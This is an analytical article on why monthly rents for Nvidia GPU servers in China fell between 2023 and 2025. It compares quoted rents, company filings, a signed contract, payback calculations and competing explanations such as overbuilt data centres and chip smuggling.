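# The fall in GPU server rents in China, 2023 to 2025

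## How AI servers are rented in China, and the shortage of 2023

Companies that train and run artificial intelligence models need large numbers of graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The most sought-after GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. They are expensive, and the United States government restricts their sale to China, so many Chinese companies rent servers that others have managed to buy. Rents climbed during 2023 and then dropped. In early 2024 sellers were asking 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. By October 2024 they were asking about 75,000, which was 38% below the bottom of the earlier range and 58% below the top. Rents rose again in 2026.

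Observers have blamed the fall in rents on a glut of data centres, smuggled chips, weak US export controls, and a worldwide decline in GPU rents. These explanations have different implications for China's AI industry and for American policy, but they all rely on a small number of reported prices. How well those prices support any of the explanations depends on exactly what was for rent, who quoted the price, and how abnormal the 2023 market was.

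### The server and its rent

The usual unit of rental is a whole GPU server, a machine with eight AI chips that one tenant has to itself. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Why Computing Power Leasing Is Booming* describes two other models, renting by volume of computing capacity and renting by the single GPU, but the rents that traders and journalists quote are mostly monthly figures for a full server. SMM (Shanghai Metals Market), a price-reporting company, began publishing Chinese GPU rents in July 2026. Its H100 rent covers the electricity that the chips draw, an internet connection of up to 1 gigabit per second and the storage drives inside the case. Hosting, maintenance and any software platform for running language models cost extra. SMM's prices include 13% value-added tax, so 75,000 yuan on its terms is about 66,400 before tax, and two quotes for the same machine can differ by that much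 simply because only one includes the tax.

Outside China, prices usually come per GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so:

yuan per GPU-hour = monthly server rent ÷ (8 × 720) = monthly server rent ÷ 5,760

A rent of 180,000 yuan a month is 31.25 yuan (about $4.38) per GPU-hour, and 75,000 yuan is 13.02 yuan (about $1.82). The dollar figures use a rate of roughly 7.14 yuan to the dollar, which is implied by the conversions in KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*. The tenant pays for all 720 hours in the month whether or not the chips are busy, so a company that uses its server half the time pays double for each useful hour.

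Press reports differ on whether the rents were for one GPU or a whole server. KrASIA gave the early-2024 range of 120,000 to 180,000 yuan as a rent "per card per month". That cannot be right, because it would make one month's rent most of the price of an H100, which cost about 200,000 yuan at the height of the black market. TechSpot, retelling an investigation by MIT Technology Review, gave the figures of 180,000 and 75,000 yuan as rents for a server with eight GPUs.

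The large cloud companies owned the most Nvidia chips in China, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had become less willing to rent out servers because they wanted them for their own work, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechPowerUp. Start-ups competed for what remained, some with public "computing vouchers" worth $140,000 to $280,000. Smaller cloud companies, local computing centres and listed companies new to the business filled part of the gap. At least 30 cities were building or planning computing centres by September 2023. The main business of one newcomer, Winner Technology (汇纳科技), was analysing how shoppers moved through shopping centres.

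Winner entered the business through a partnership with Sichuan Bingji Technology, a specialist lessor founded in 2020. The stock-exchange notice announcing the deal, 汇纳科技's *关于投资四川并济科技有限公司并合作设立子公司的公告* (2023), lists Bingji's customers as telecom operators, research institutes, state-owned enterprises and listed companies, which trained models for uses such as speech recognition, manufacturing and biomedicine. Bingji agreed to let Winner operate up to 200 of its A100 servers, each for at least two years, with fees settled monthly.

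Other tenants rent a server for a month or less. A long-term contract in this market is a lease of a year or more, often three to five years, at a price agreed in advance. It protects both sides from later price changes. A landlord who signed one in 2023 could keep collecting the 2023 rent long after quoted rents had dropped, provided the tenant kept paying.

### Export controls and the chips on offer

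On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export two of its data-centre chips to China, the A100 of 2020 and its successor, the H100 of 2022. Nvidia disclosed this in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The government used an "is informed" letter, which officials rarely do, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). Accounts of the US export controls usually start with the general rule that followed in October. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published it on 13 October, and its provisions on advanced chips took effect on the 21st.

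The rule set technical thresholds rather than naming products. One was a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Officials would by default refuse a licence to sell chips above the thresholds to China. Nvidia responded by slowing the links between its chips and selling the slower versions to Chinese customers as the A800 and the H800.

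On 17 October 2023 Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new rule required export licences for the A100, A800, H100 and H800, for complete systems containing them, and for future chips of similar performance. The rule applied to any buyer whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. Nvidia expected it to take effect 30 days after publication, but on 23 October the US government brought it into force immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had been trying to ship some of its 2024 Chinese orders before the deadline, with about $5 billion of orders at stake.

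Nvidia then designed a third generation of permitted chips, the H20, L20 and L2, which South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes as replacements for the blocked models. By February 2024 Nvidia was shipping alternatives that needed no licence, and Washington had granted it no licences for the restricted chips, according to Fortune (2024). China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, once as high as a quarter, had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage.

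The rules cut off new supply, but servers already in Chinese data centres kept running. There had been hardly any lawful supply of the H100 in China, because the licence requirement came before the chip did. Most H100 servers for rent there must therefore have come through resellers and smugglers, as must most servers with the H200, a 2023 version with more memory. The main domestic alternative in the rental market was Huawei's Ascend 910B.

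### Where the prices come from

Quoted rents, the prices that sellers ask or traders report, are the most common evidence and the weakest. They respond quickly to the market, but there may be no tenant paying them. List prices on cloud companies' websites are easier to check, though big customers negotiate discounts and prices vary widely between sellers. The large Chinese clouds often charged two to four times as much as small ones, according to techovedas' *Chinese Cloud Providers Undercut AWS*, which drew on Financial Times reporting from 2024.

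Signed contracts would settle most disagreements about rents, but few become public. Winner's notice gives the number of servers, the minimum term and the payment schedule, but not the rent. An index combines many prices by a fixed method. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes one built by polling cloud companies and buyers for each type of chip and each length of lease, from on-demand to five years. SemiAnalysis has kept such indexes since 2023, but for its clients' use, and SMM's Chinese series did not yet exist. Anyone reconstructing Chinese rents from 2023 to 2025 therefore has to use scattered press reports, brokers' notes and company filings, which mix chips, lease lengths and tax treatments.

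In September 2023 two analysts at the broker Huaxin Securities, 宝 and 任 (2023), assumed in *布局算力租赁业务，打造新增长极* that an A100 server cost 1.2 million yuan to buy and 50,000 yuan a month to rent, or 8.68 yuan per GPU-hour. Their note recommended Winner's shares, and the assumption would deserve little trust on its own. But it can be checked against Bingji's unaudited accounts, which show revenue of 92.8 million yuan for January to July 2023, when the company operated a little over 320 servers of its own, mostly with A100 and A800 chips. That works out at about 41,000 yuan per server per month, or 47,000 with 13% tax added. The estimate is rough, because the fleet may have been smaller earlier in the year and some revenue may have come from other services. Still, it is based on money that customers owed or paid, and it suggests that 50,000 yuan a month was about right for an A100 server before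 the autumn.

### The shortage of 2023

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush among Chinese companies to build language models. By the count that 宝 and 任 used, Chinese companies had released 130 models by July 2023, compared with 138 in the rest of the world. Between December 2022 and April 2023, the price of an A100 rose 37.5%, the price of an A800 rose 20%, and delivery times increased from one month to three.

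In April Chinese media reported that Inspur, the country's largest maker of AI servers with 37% of the market, would raise its prices by about 20%. Sugon, another manufacturer, also raised its prices, but Liang and Chan could not establish by how much (*Tight GPU supply reportedly prompts Chinese firms to raise AI server prices*). Some of their sources said that only servers with Nvidia chips had become more expensive, which suggests that the cause was the chips rather than costs or demand across the server industry.

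Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* reports that in the middle of 2023, the price of an A800 card rose from around 90,000 yuan to nearly 110,000 in two weeks on rumours of a tighter US ban. The ban came three months later. Large cloud providers were charging about $2 to $3 per GPU-hour at the time, or roughly 84,000 to 125,000 yuan a month for eight chips at that summer's exchange rate, far above Bingji's average. An executive at the computer-vision company CloudWalk said renting cost 50 to 100% more than building one's own data centre. Companies rented anyway because they could not get the chips.

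Investors saw an opportunity. The analysts 宝 and 任 calculated that training a model the size of GPT-3 for a month needed 128 A100 servers, which would cost 154 million yuan to buy or 6.4 million to rent. This comparison makes renting look better than it is, because the buyer still has the servers after the month ends. At that rent, the owner would recover the purchase price in 24 months, not counting the cost of power, space and staff. The analysts still expected Winner, which had lost 38 million yuan in 2022, to earn 170 million in 2025. Winner bought 5% of Bingji at a valuation of 1 billion yuan, about 44 times Bingji's 2022 profit. Bingji had about 320 servers and was building a data centre with room for 2,800 more.

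The October 2023 controls seemed at first to prove the optimists right. On 14 November Winner announced that it was doubling its charges for high-performance servers with immediate effect. According to *China's Winner Tech Hits Limit Up Two Days in a Row* (Wu and Liao, 2023), an employee said the company was following an increase by Bingji. Such an announcement is weak evidence of what tenants paid, and Winner gave no figures for its computing business. If the old rent for an A100 server was near 50,000 yuan, the new one would have been around 100,000. Winner posted the news on the messaging service WeChat at 10:21 in the morning, deleted it, and put it back after the formal stock-exchange announcement at 11:52. Its shares rose 20% that day and another 12.3% the next, and the Shenzhen exchange wrote to ask whether the informal post had influenced investors.

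Purchase prices were highest on the black market. A single H100 sold for as much as 200,000 yuan at the peak, according to a contractor whose account TechSpot retold. TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted* gives a price of 3 million yuan for a complete server with eight H100s, 40 to 50% above the official price of $280,000 to $300,000. Sun (2024) also put the peak server price above 3 million yuan. None of these sources dates the peak precisely. The chip and server prices are hard to reconcile, because eight chips at 200,000 yuan come to 1.6 million, and the rest of the server is not worth another 1.4 million. The two prices probably refer to different months or different versions of the chip.

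Sun recalled that resellers in 2023 were posting messages such as "Hurry and buy, 30% deposit, only serious buyers are welcome!" Even at 3 million yuan, a server could look like a sensible purchase. Leaving aside running costs, it would pay for itself in under 17 months if it rented for 180,000 yuan a month, and in 25 months at 120,000. A construction boom followed, as leasing GPUs to companies training models was seen, according to TechSpot, as a guaranteed success.

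Winner's results were poor. 汇纳科技's *关于合作设立四川汇算智算科技有限公司的进展公告* (2024), a notice to shareholders ten months after the price rise, describes a market in which sellers of servers kept changing their prices and failed to deliver what they had contracted to. Winner's joint venture with Bingji had managed to buy only 78 machines, and its investment had stopped at about 30% of the planned 470 million yuan. The company wrote that customers would not accept large increases in the price of computing services, so it could not pass on what it was paying. Winner had a motive to blame the market, since it was asking shareholders to approve a cut in the venture's annual profit target from 50 million yuan to 15 million. But the admission is hard to reconcile with the doubling it had advertised in November, and it suggests that in late 2023 server prices rose much faster than the rents tenants would pay.

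## How far rents fell in 2024 and 2025

The most widely repeated figures for the fall come from a single article by 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet. It reported that the monthly rent for an H100 server fell from 120,000–180,000 yuan to around 75,000 yuan in ten months. KrASIA published the article in English in October 2024.

Rents fell by 50% if measured from 150,000 yuan, the middle of the earlier range, to 75,000 yuan, the later rent reported by both KrASIA and TechSpot. KrASIA also describes the fall as "about 50%", which is reasonable, but nobody knows whether most deals in early 2024 were near the middle of the range. Neither source supports the later rent of 70,000 yuan that is sometimes cited.

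AI companies had typically rented several servers for a year at a time, according to KrASIA, but in 2024 some computing centres began renting out a few chips for a few hours. KrASIA does not give the lease length for either rent. Short leases usually cost more per month than long ones, so if the 75,000 was for a shorter lease than the earlier figures, the rent for an identical lease fell by more than 50%.

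KrASIA also reports that rents for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that some companies use for AI, fell from roughly 13,000 yuan a month to between 7,000 and 8,000 over the same ten months, a drop of 38 to 46%. The similar size of the two declines makes both slightly more credible, though they come from the same reporting.

### One chip or one server

KrASIA mistakenly labeled the H100 rents as per card rather than per server. If they were per card, the early-2024 rents would have covered even the chip's peak price in five to seven weeks.

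The 4090 figures have the same problem. KrASIA gives 18,000 to 19,000 yuan as a past high for the card's price, so a card renting for 13,000 yuan a month would have recovered that in about six weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's estimate that an H100 computing centre could need more than five years to break even. The article most likely gives rents for eight chips as rents for one, through a slip in writing or translation, since its H100 rents appear in a sentence that starts with the fact that customers typically rent the chips in groups of eight.

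TechSpot correctly gives the rents per server, and takes its figures of 180,000 yuan for the old rent and 75,000 for the new one from a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. These are almost certainly 36Kr's figures from five months earlier rather than a second reading of the market, because both match exactly and TechSpot names no trader or contract behind them. TechSpot doesn't give their original date. It also leaves out the 120,000 yuan at the low end of 36Kr's early range, which makes the fall look like 58% rather than between 38% and 58%.

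36Kr reported the rent of 75,000 yuan three months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. TechSpot's article doesn't date the rent and is largely about how DeepSeek upset the data-centre business, so a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek caused rents to fall to that level.

### The A100 and the large clouds

Better evidence for the A100 comes from the Financial Times, which reported in September 2024 on what four small Chinese cloud companies were charging. They asked about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100 chips, against about $10 for a similar service in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. Over a 720-hour month:

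$6 × 720 = $4,320, or about 30,800 yuan

$10 × 720 = $7,200, or about 51,400 yuan

The first figure, "about $6" an hour, works out at 75 cents per GPU-hour. Because it is rounded, the actual price could be anywhere from $5.50 to $6.50, or 28,300 to 33,400 yuan a month. An hourly price can also overstate what a tenant pays for a whole month, because many providers discount longer commitments.

A year earlier, analysts at Huaxin Securities had assumed a rent of 50,000 yuan for an A100 server, and the lessor Sichuan Bingji was charging about 47,000 with tax, judging by its accounts. The fall to 30,800 is 38% from the first figure and 34% from the second. The fall from the peak may have been steeper, because Winner Technology announced a doubling of its charges in November 2023, but there is no reliable A100 rent for early 2024 to confirm this.

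At two to four times the small companies' prices, Alibaba and ByteDance would have charged $12 to $24 an hour, or 62,000 to 123,000 yuan a month. Tom's Hardware adds that discounts brought their rates into line with the $15 to $32 charged by Amazon Web Services, the largest American cloud company. These figures don't fit together well, because a discount on $12 to $24 should give a rate near or below the bottom of Amazon's range. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) mentions that the large companies emphasize stable and secure service and are reluctant to use smuggled chips, which may explain their higher prices. A customer's choice of cloud company could affect its bill more than the whole fall in A100 rents over the previous year.

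List prices could be even further from what traders were quoting. Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024), a price sheet for a government subsidy scheme in Hong Kong, lists a server with eight H800 chips at HK$320,000 a month, or about 293,000 yuan. That is well above the top of 36Kr's range for the H100, although the H800 is the H100 with slower links. The specification includes fast networking and 15 terabytes of storage for each server, but these could hardly account for most of the difference. This list price from outside the mainland would badly distort any average of Chinese rents.

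Some Chinese companies avoided the mainland market altogether. Osawa and Holmes reported in The Information, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Smaller foreign cloud companies did the same. Mainland rents therefore cover only part of what Chinese companies were paying for computing, and tenants who could rent abroad would have compared mainland quotes with foreign prices.

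### A signed contract from 2025

For 2025 there is a rental contract, which is better evidence than a quote. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published it in December. The institutes rented five servers for one month from 北京澜启智算科技 (Beijing Lanqi Zhisuan Technology). The contract's number, LQ-2025-092801, suggests a date of 28 September.

Four of the servers had eight H200 chips each and cost 74,900 yuan a month per server. The fifth had eight A800 chips and cost 25,500 yuan a month, but the institute rented it for 29 of the month's 31 days and owed 23,854 yuan. With 10,000 yuan for 20 terabytes of shared storage, the total was 333,454 yuan.

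A landlord and a tenant agreed on these prices, and because the lease ran for only a month, the prices reflect the market at the time. But this was one small deal with a public research institute, and larger or longer-term customers may have paid less.

An H200 server therefore rented for 74,900 yuan in the autumn of 2025, about the same as the 75,000 yuan 36Kr had reported for an H100 server a year earlier. The H200 is the better chip, with 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Tenants would have had little reason to pay more for the older chip, so 75,000 yuan is a sensible ceiling for an H100 server at that date. The actual rent was probably lower. In autumn 2024 an H100 server rented for about 2.4 times as much as an A100 server, and if that ratio still held, the A800 price in the contract would imply roughly 62,000 yuan for an H100 server. This estimate is rough because it combines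 three prices of different kinds.

Tenants could rent a better machine for about the same money as a year earlier, though the exact difference depends on tax. The contract's prices include 6% tax, so the H200 rent was about 70,700 yuan before tax. 36Kr's figure of 75,000 yuan for the H100 may or may not include tax. The H200 was 6% cheaper than the H100 had been if that figure excludes tax, and 6% more expensive if it includes tax at 13%, the rate in SMM's prices.

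The institute's rent also covered round-the-clock technical support and 5 terabytes of storage with each H200 server. The landlord had to keep each server available 99.5% of the time. If it missed that target because of its own failures, it owed the institute three times the lost hours. SMM's quote leaves out maintenance, so it should be somewhat lower for the same hardware.

The A800 rent, which extends the record for the older generation of chips, is 17% below the September 2024 rent of 30,800 yuan. Because the "$6" is rounded, the actual gap could be anywhere from 10% to 24%. The A800's slower links between chips may explain part of the difference, although they matter most in jobs where many chips constantly exchange data.

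The best-supported estimate is that rents fell 41% over the two years from 2023, less than the 58% in headlines about the H100. It uses only money that customers had paid, owed or agreed to pay. Bingji's revenue in the first seven months of 2023 was about 41,000 yuan per server per month before tax, from a fleet of mostly A100 and A800 servers. The A800 in the Shenzhen contract rented for about 24,100 yuan a month before tax. The two figures differ in their mix of chips and the lengths of the leases.

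### The rents side by side

Huawei's Ascend 910B is missing from the table below because published rents for it before 2026 are very hard to find. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) gives quotes of 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month for a server, but they date from July 2026. Earlier rents may be scarce partly because few tenants wanted the chips. A technical expert at a computing centre, interviewed in Sun's *Shifting Dynamics in AI Computing Power* (2024), complained that telecom operators had built clusters of tens of thousands of domestic chips before customers could readily use them. Without a series of rents for the 910B, it is impossible to know whether rents for Chinese chips fell alongside those for Nvidia's.

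Monthly rents are in yuan for an eight-chip server, and conversions from other currencies use a rate of 7.14 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Chip | Rent per month | Per GPU-hour | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jul 2023 | Mostly A100 and A800 | about 41,000 before tax | 7.12 | Bingji's accounts | Revenue divided by number of servers; unaudited |
| Sep 2023 | A100 | 50,000 | 8.68 | Huaxin Securities | Broker's assumption |
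| Early 2024 | H100 | 120,000–180,000 | 20.83–31.25 | KrASIA | Quoted rent |
| 2024 | H800, Hong Kong | about 293,000 | 50.86 | Cyberport | List price |
| Sep 2024 | A100 | about 30,800 | 5.36 | Tom's Hardware | Hourly price at four small clouds, from the Financial Times |
| Oct 2024 | H100 | 75,000 | 13.02 | KrASIA | Quoted rent |
| Mar 2025 | H100 | 75,000 | 13.02 | TechSpot | Probably a repeat of the October figure |
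| Autumn 2025 | H200 | 74,900 | 13.00 | Shenzhen contract | Signed contract, 6% tax included |
| Autumn 2025 | A800 | 25,500 | 4.43 | Shenzhen contract | Signed contract, 6% tax included |

The H100 has only two independent entries, both from one article, and none for 2025. Rents seem to have fallen steeply in the first ten months of 2024 and more slowly over the following year. In October 2024, an analyst told 36Kr that rents for older chips could drop further once Nvidia's next generation went on sale and would probably not steady within six months.

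### How long a server took to pay for itself

Owners had bought servers expecting to recover the price much sooner than the lower rents allowed. Before running costs and any time without a tenant, a 3-million-yuan server would have paid for itself in about 17 months at the highest rents, but needed 40 months at 75,000 yuan a month.

TrendForce, again drawing on the Financial Times, reports that a server with eight H100 chips from the American manufacturer Supermicro cost as much as 3.2 million yuan after the controls of October 2023, and about 2.5 million by September 2024. Sun put the price at around 2.3 million that November. At a rent of 75,000 yuan a month, recovering these later prices would take 33 and 31 months. Purchase prices had dropped by a little under a quarter while rents had dropped by 38 to 58%, so even buyers at the lower prices faced a longer wait than investors in 2023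 had expected.

An industry source told 36Kr that a whole H100 computing centre would take more than five years to recover its cost. KrASIA does not show the calculation, but the estimate is easy to reach from the numbers for a single server. A server that costs 3 million yuan has to clear 50,000 yuan a month to recover that in five years. At a rent of 75,000 yuan a month, it would take longer if running costs and empty periods used up more than a third of the income.

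Falling rents lead to a similar answer even with no running costs at all. An industry veteran told 36Kr that the rent for a typical AI chip drops by about 80% over five years. Spread evenly, that is about 2.65% a month, and the most that a server starting at 75,000 yuan could ever earn is:

75,000 ÷ 0.0265 ≈ 2.83 million yuan

On that assumption, a server bought for 3 million would never pay for itself. The next table compares a constant rent with one that declines at the veteran's rate.

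| Purchase price (yuan) | Starting rent per month (yuan) | Payback at constant rent | Payback at declining rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 180,000 | 17 months | 22 months |
| 3.0 million | 120,000 | 25 months | 40 months |
| 3.0 million | 75,000 | 40 months | never |
| 2.5 million | 75,000 | 33 months | 80 months |
| 2.3 million | 75,000 | 31 months | 62 months |

The last row, which uses the November 2024 purchase price, comes to just over five years. The match with 36Kr's source may be a coincidence, but it makes the estimate believable. H100 rents also fell faster during 2024 than under the veteran's rule, which implies a drop of only about 24% in ten months.

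Owners of A100 servers did no better. Huaxin's analysts had used a purchase price of 1.2 million yuan and a payback period of 24 months. At a rent of 30,800 yuan a month, the payback period rose to 39 months, and at the Shenzhen contract's rate for an A800, it rose to 47. One expert told 36Kr that operators could shorten the payback period to as little as two years by also selling other AI services. These would have included work such as adapting models for customers, which many of the new operators had never done.

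## Why rents fell: too many data centres, smuggled chips or a worldwide decline

Most explanations start with the data centres that companies and local governments built during the shortage. They announced over 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot. Many of the builders were new to computing, including a maker of monosodium glutamate and a dye maker. Some wanted subsidies, state loans or cheap electricity, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Such owners could tolerate low rents or empty servers for longer than a company that depended on its rental income.

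Meanwhile, fewer companies wanted to train models, which most of the new data centres were built for. More than 140 companies had registered to build large language models, but only about 10% were still active at the end of 2024, according to AIwire. In Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), Hong Rui, the president of a computing company, dates the change to around June 2024. By then it was clear that spending more on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, might not bring the expected returns. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the start-up 01.AI, argued that companies should stop pre-training once their results were no better than those of free open-source models.

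This change in demand came at the right time to explain the fall in rents. The timing of the building boom fits less well, because a computing centre takes 12 to 24 months to build. Wallstreetcn counts 791 tenders for such centres in the first half of 2024, about five times as many as a year earlier, but those centres would have opened between early 2025 and mid-2026. The centres that helped push rents down by October 2024 must have been under way by the autumn of 2023. The number of projects announced therefore overstates the supply added by then, although some landlords may have cut prices early because they expected more.

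Rents had already dropped to 75,000 yuan when DeepSeek released R1, but the model may have pushed them both down and up afterwards. R1 matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and smaller companies gave up plans to pre-train their own, according to AIwire. This left fewer companies renting servers for training. But anyone could download R1, and other companies rushed to run copies of it, which kept demand for Nvidia's H20 and H100 strong.

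A shortage of skilled staff and nearby customers was probably a bigger handicap for remote data centres than their distance from users. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms produce more power than the grid can absorb. The surplus power is a good reason to train models there, but critics of the boom argue that many data centres were in the wrong places for inference, which means running a finished model for users. A Huawei vice-president quoted by Wallstreetcn wanted inference delays of no more than 5 to 10 milliseconds, which requires being close to users. A signal in optical fibre travels 1,500 kilometres and back in about 15 milliseconds, which adds little to the wait for a model that reasons at length and can take dozens of seconds to answer. One new data centre in Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, gave local companies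 free computing vouchers and still struggled to find users, according to TechSpot.

### What the 80% idle figure measures

The most striking evidence of a glut is the claim that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity in China stood idle. AIwire repeated it from MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese news outlets. The figure is an upper limit rather than an average, and it doesn't cover all the AI servers in China. AIwire gives no number of chips or list of sites behind it. A newly opened centre still looking for its first tenants would count as idle, as would chips still in their boxes, which a technology executive told Wallstreetcn were common in 2024.

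This figure is different from utilisation, the share of a chip's computing capacity that does useful work. A tenant can pay for every hour of a server and still leave much of its capacity unused. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put utilisation in China at 30%, but even OpenAI reportedly reached only 32 to 36% when it trained GPT-4.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a government research institute, supports a milder version of the claim. It wrote in November 2025 that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, and it singled out those led by local governments and state-owned companies as needing improvement. It gave no national vacancy rate.

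Low rents also caused some of the idleness. TechSpot reports that some operators chose to leave their facilities idle rather than run them at a loss. Servers withdrawn from the market no longer compete for tenants, so they stop pushing rents down.

### Litong's full servers

Litong Electronics (利通电子), whose older business is stamping metal parts for televisions, was another newcomer, but it had rented out most of its server capacity. *关于上海证券交易所对公司2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), the company's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, puts its capacity at 15,000 petaflops at the end of 2024. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. Litong had rented out 13,000 petaflops, or 87%. This included 3,000 petaflops abroad, which Litong leased and then rented to its own customers. Excluding that capacity, it had rented out 10,000 of about 12,000 petaflops, or 83%.

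Litong's contracts ran for 36 or 60 months, and its gross margin on rentals in 2024 was 35%. The 53% margin it reported for its whole computing business is misleading as a guide to rents, because Litong counted only its profit on some servers it resold as revenue, which gave that part of the business a margin of 100%. With those sales and its foreign rentals counted in full, the overall margin was 21%.

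The reply also makes it possible to estimate what long-term tenants paid. The 36-month contracts were worth 2.508 billion yuan, and the equipment behind them cost 2.104 billion, both with tax:

2.508 billion ÷ 36 = 69.7 million yuan a month, or 3.3% of the purchase price

On a server bought for 2.5 million yuan, that is about 83,000 yuan a month, some 10% more than the 75,000 36Kr reported in October 2024. The comparison is rough, because Litong does not name the chips and its price includes hosting and support. But it suggests that a server owner with three-year contracts was earning at least as much as the quoted rent, and had a customer for all three years.

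The contracts were less lucrative than the 35% margin implies. Over three years they bring in only 19% more than the equipment cost, and Litong must cover data-centre space, staff and interest from that. Its profit therefore depends on finding tenants for three-year-old servers at a decent rent. Litong expects its servers to last more than five years, but nobody knew in 2024 what older servers would rent for.

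Three Chinese customers provided 99% of Litong's rental revenue. Two of them signed in June and July 2024, in the middle of the fall in quoted rents. This matches the account of Liu Jingqian, a large-model specialist at China Telecom, who told Wallstreetcn that customers for computing power were concentrated in a few leading companies on long-term agreements. He said computing centres elsewhere were scattered and small, with perhaps 100 or 200 units each. Companies pre-training the largest models wanted clusters of over 10,000 chips.

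So the market had probably split between large clusters on long contracts and small lots that few tenants wanted. Quoted rents would come mostly from the small lots, since lessors with three-year tenants have no spare servers to advertise. Litong is only one company, and a successful one, but two other listed lessors in its reply had gross margins of 41% and 61% on their computing businesses. Reports of full servers and of empty data centres can both be true, and a glut of small lots explains the low quotes better than a general national surplus.

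### Smuggled chips and the export controls

A new data centre adds H100 servers to the rental market only if its owner can get the chips, and most H100s in China had come through smugglers and resellers. Some observers therefore saw low rents as a sign that US export controls were failing. *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US* (Low, 2024) reposts the Financial Times article, by McMorrow and Olcott, that did most to spread this view. People in the industry told them that rents of $6 an hour for an A100 server, compared with $10 in the United States, indicated a plentiful supply of Nvidia chips. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* retold the story as evidence of "gaping holes" in the controls.

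Prices in the same article give reason to doubt that a large supply of chips was enough to make renting cheaper than in America. If it had been, the chips should have been cheaper too. But traders in Shenzhen asked $23,000 to $30,000 for an H100, and online sellers asked $31,000 to $33,000, while Nvidia was charging its customers $20,000 to $23,000. Something else must have been holding rents down, such as lower running costs, thinner profits or weaker demand.

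The head of a small Chinese cloud company said, "Engineers are cheap, power is cheap, and competition is fierce." Cheap power can explain only a little of the difference. Eight A100 chips draw about 3.2 kilowatts, and even if the whole server used twice that, electricity that was 10 cents a kilowatt-hour cheaper would save only 64 cents of the $4 hourly gap. Fierce competition is a more plausible explanation, and would be expected if server owners had too few customers.

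A100 rents are also a poor test of the export controls, because Chinese companies could stockpile the A100 before the 2022 ban and the A800 until October 2023. Rents for these chips could have been low in 2024 whether the controls let many chips through or worked on everything newer.

Other evidence points to smuggling much more clearly than the rents do, but estimates of its size are very uncertain. A start-up founder told the Financial Times that there were over 100,000 H100s in China, a guess based on how easy they were to find. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, used press reports to estimate the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines a similar calculation with a database of alleged smuggling cases, scaled up to account for undetected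 cases. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up founder (Financial Times) | To September 2024 | Over 100,000 H100s | None given |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
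| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.29 million |

These figures are only partly independent, because Grunewald and Fist cite the founder's guess as part of their evidence, and Epoch AI borrows Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about the number of sellers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million in six months of records, and considers this almost certainly an understatement. Customs data suggest that much more was diverted. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

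Smuggling on this scale could affect rents. The 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's central estimate would fill 17,500 servers, over 50 times as many as the lessor Sichuan Bingji was operating in mid-2023. But rents seem to have fallen faster in 2024 than in 2025, even though smugglers brought in three times as much computing power in 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Increased smuggling cannot explain this pattern unless demand recovered in 2025.

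Cheap A100 servers in small lots are also weak evidence of whether Chinese companies could assemble large clusters of newer chips, the main thing the controls were meant to prevent. One of the largest H100 orders that Grunewald and Fist describe was for about 2,400 chips, far short of a 10,000-chip cluster. When Bloomberg reported plans for data centres in western China with more than 100,000 restricted chips, people familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could supply so many, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

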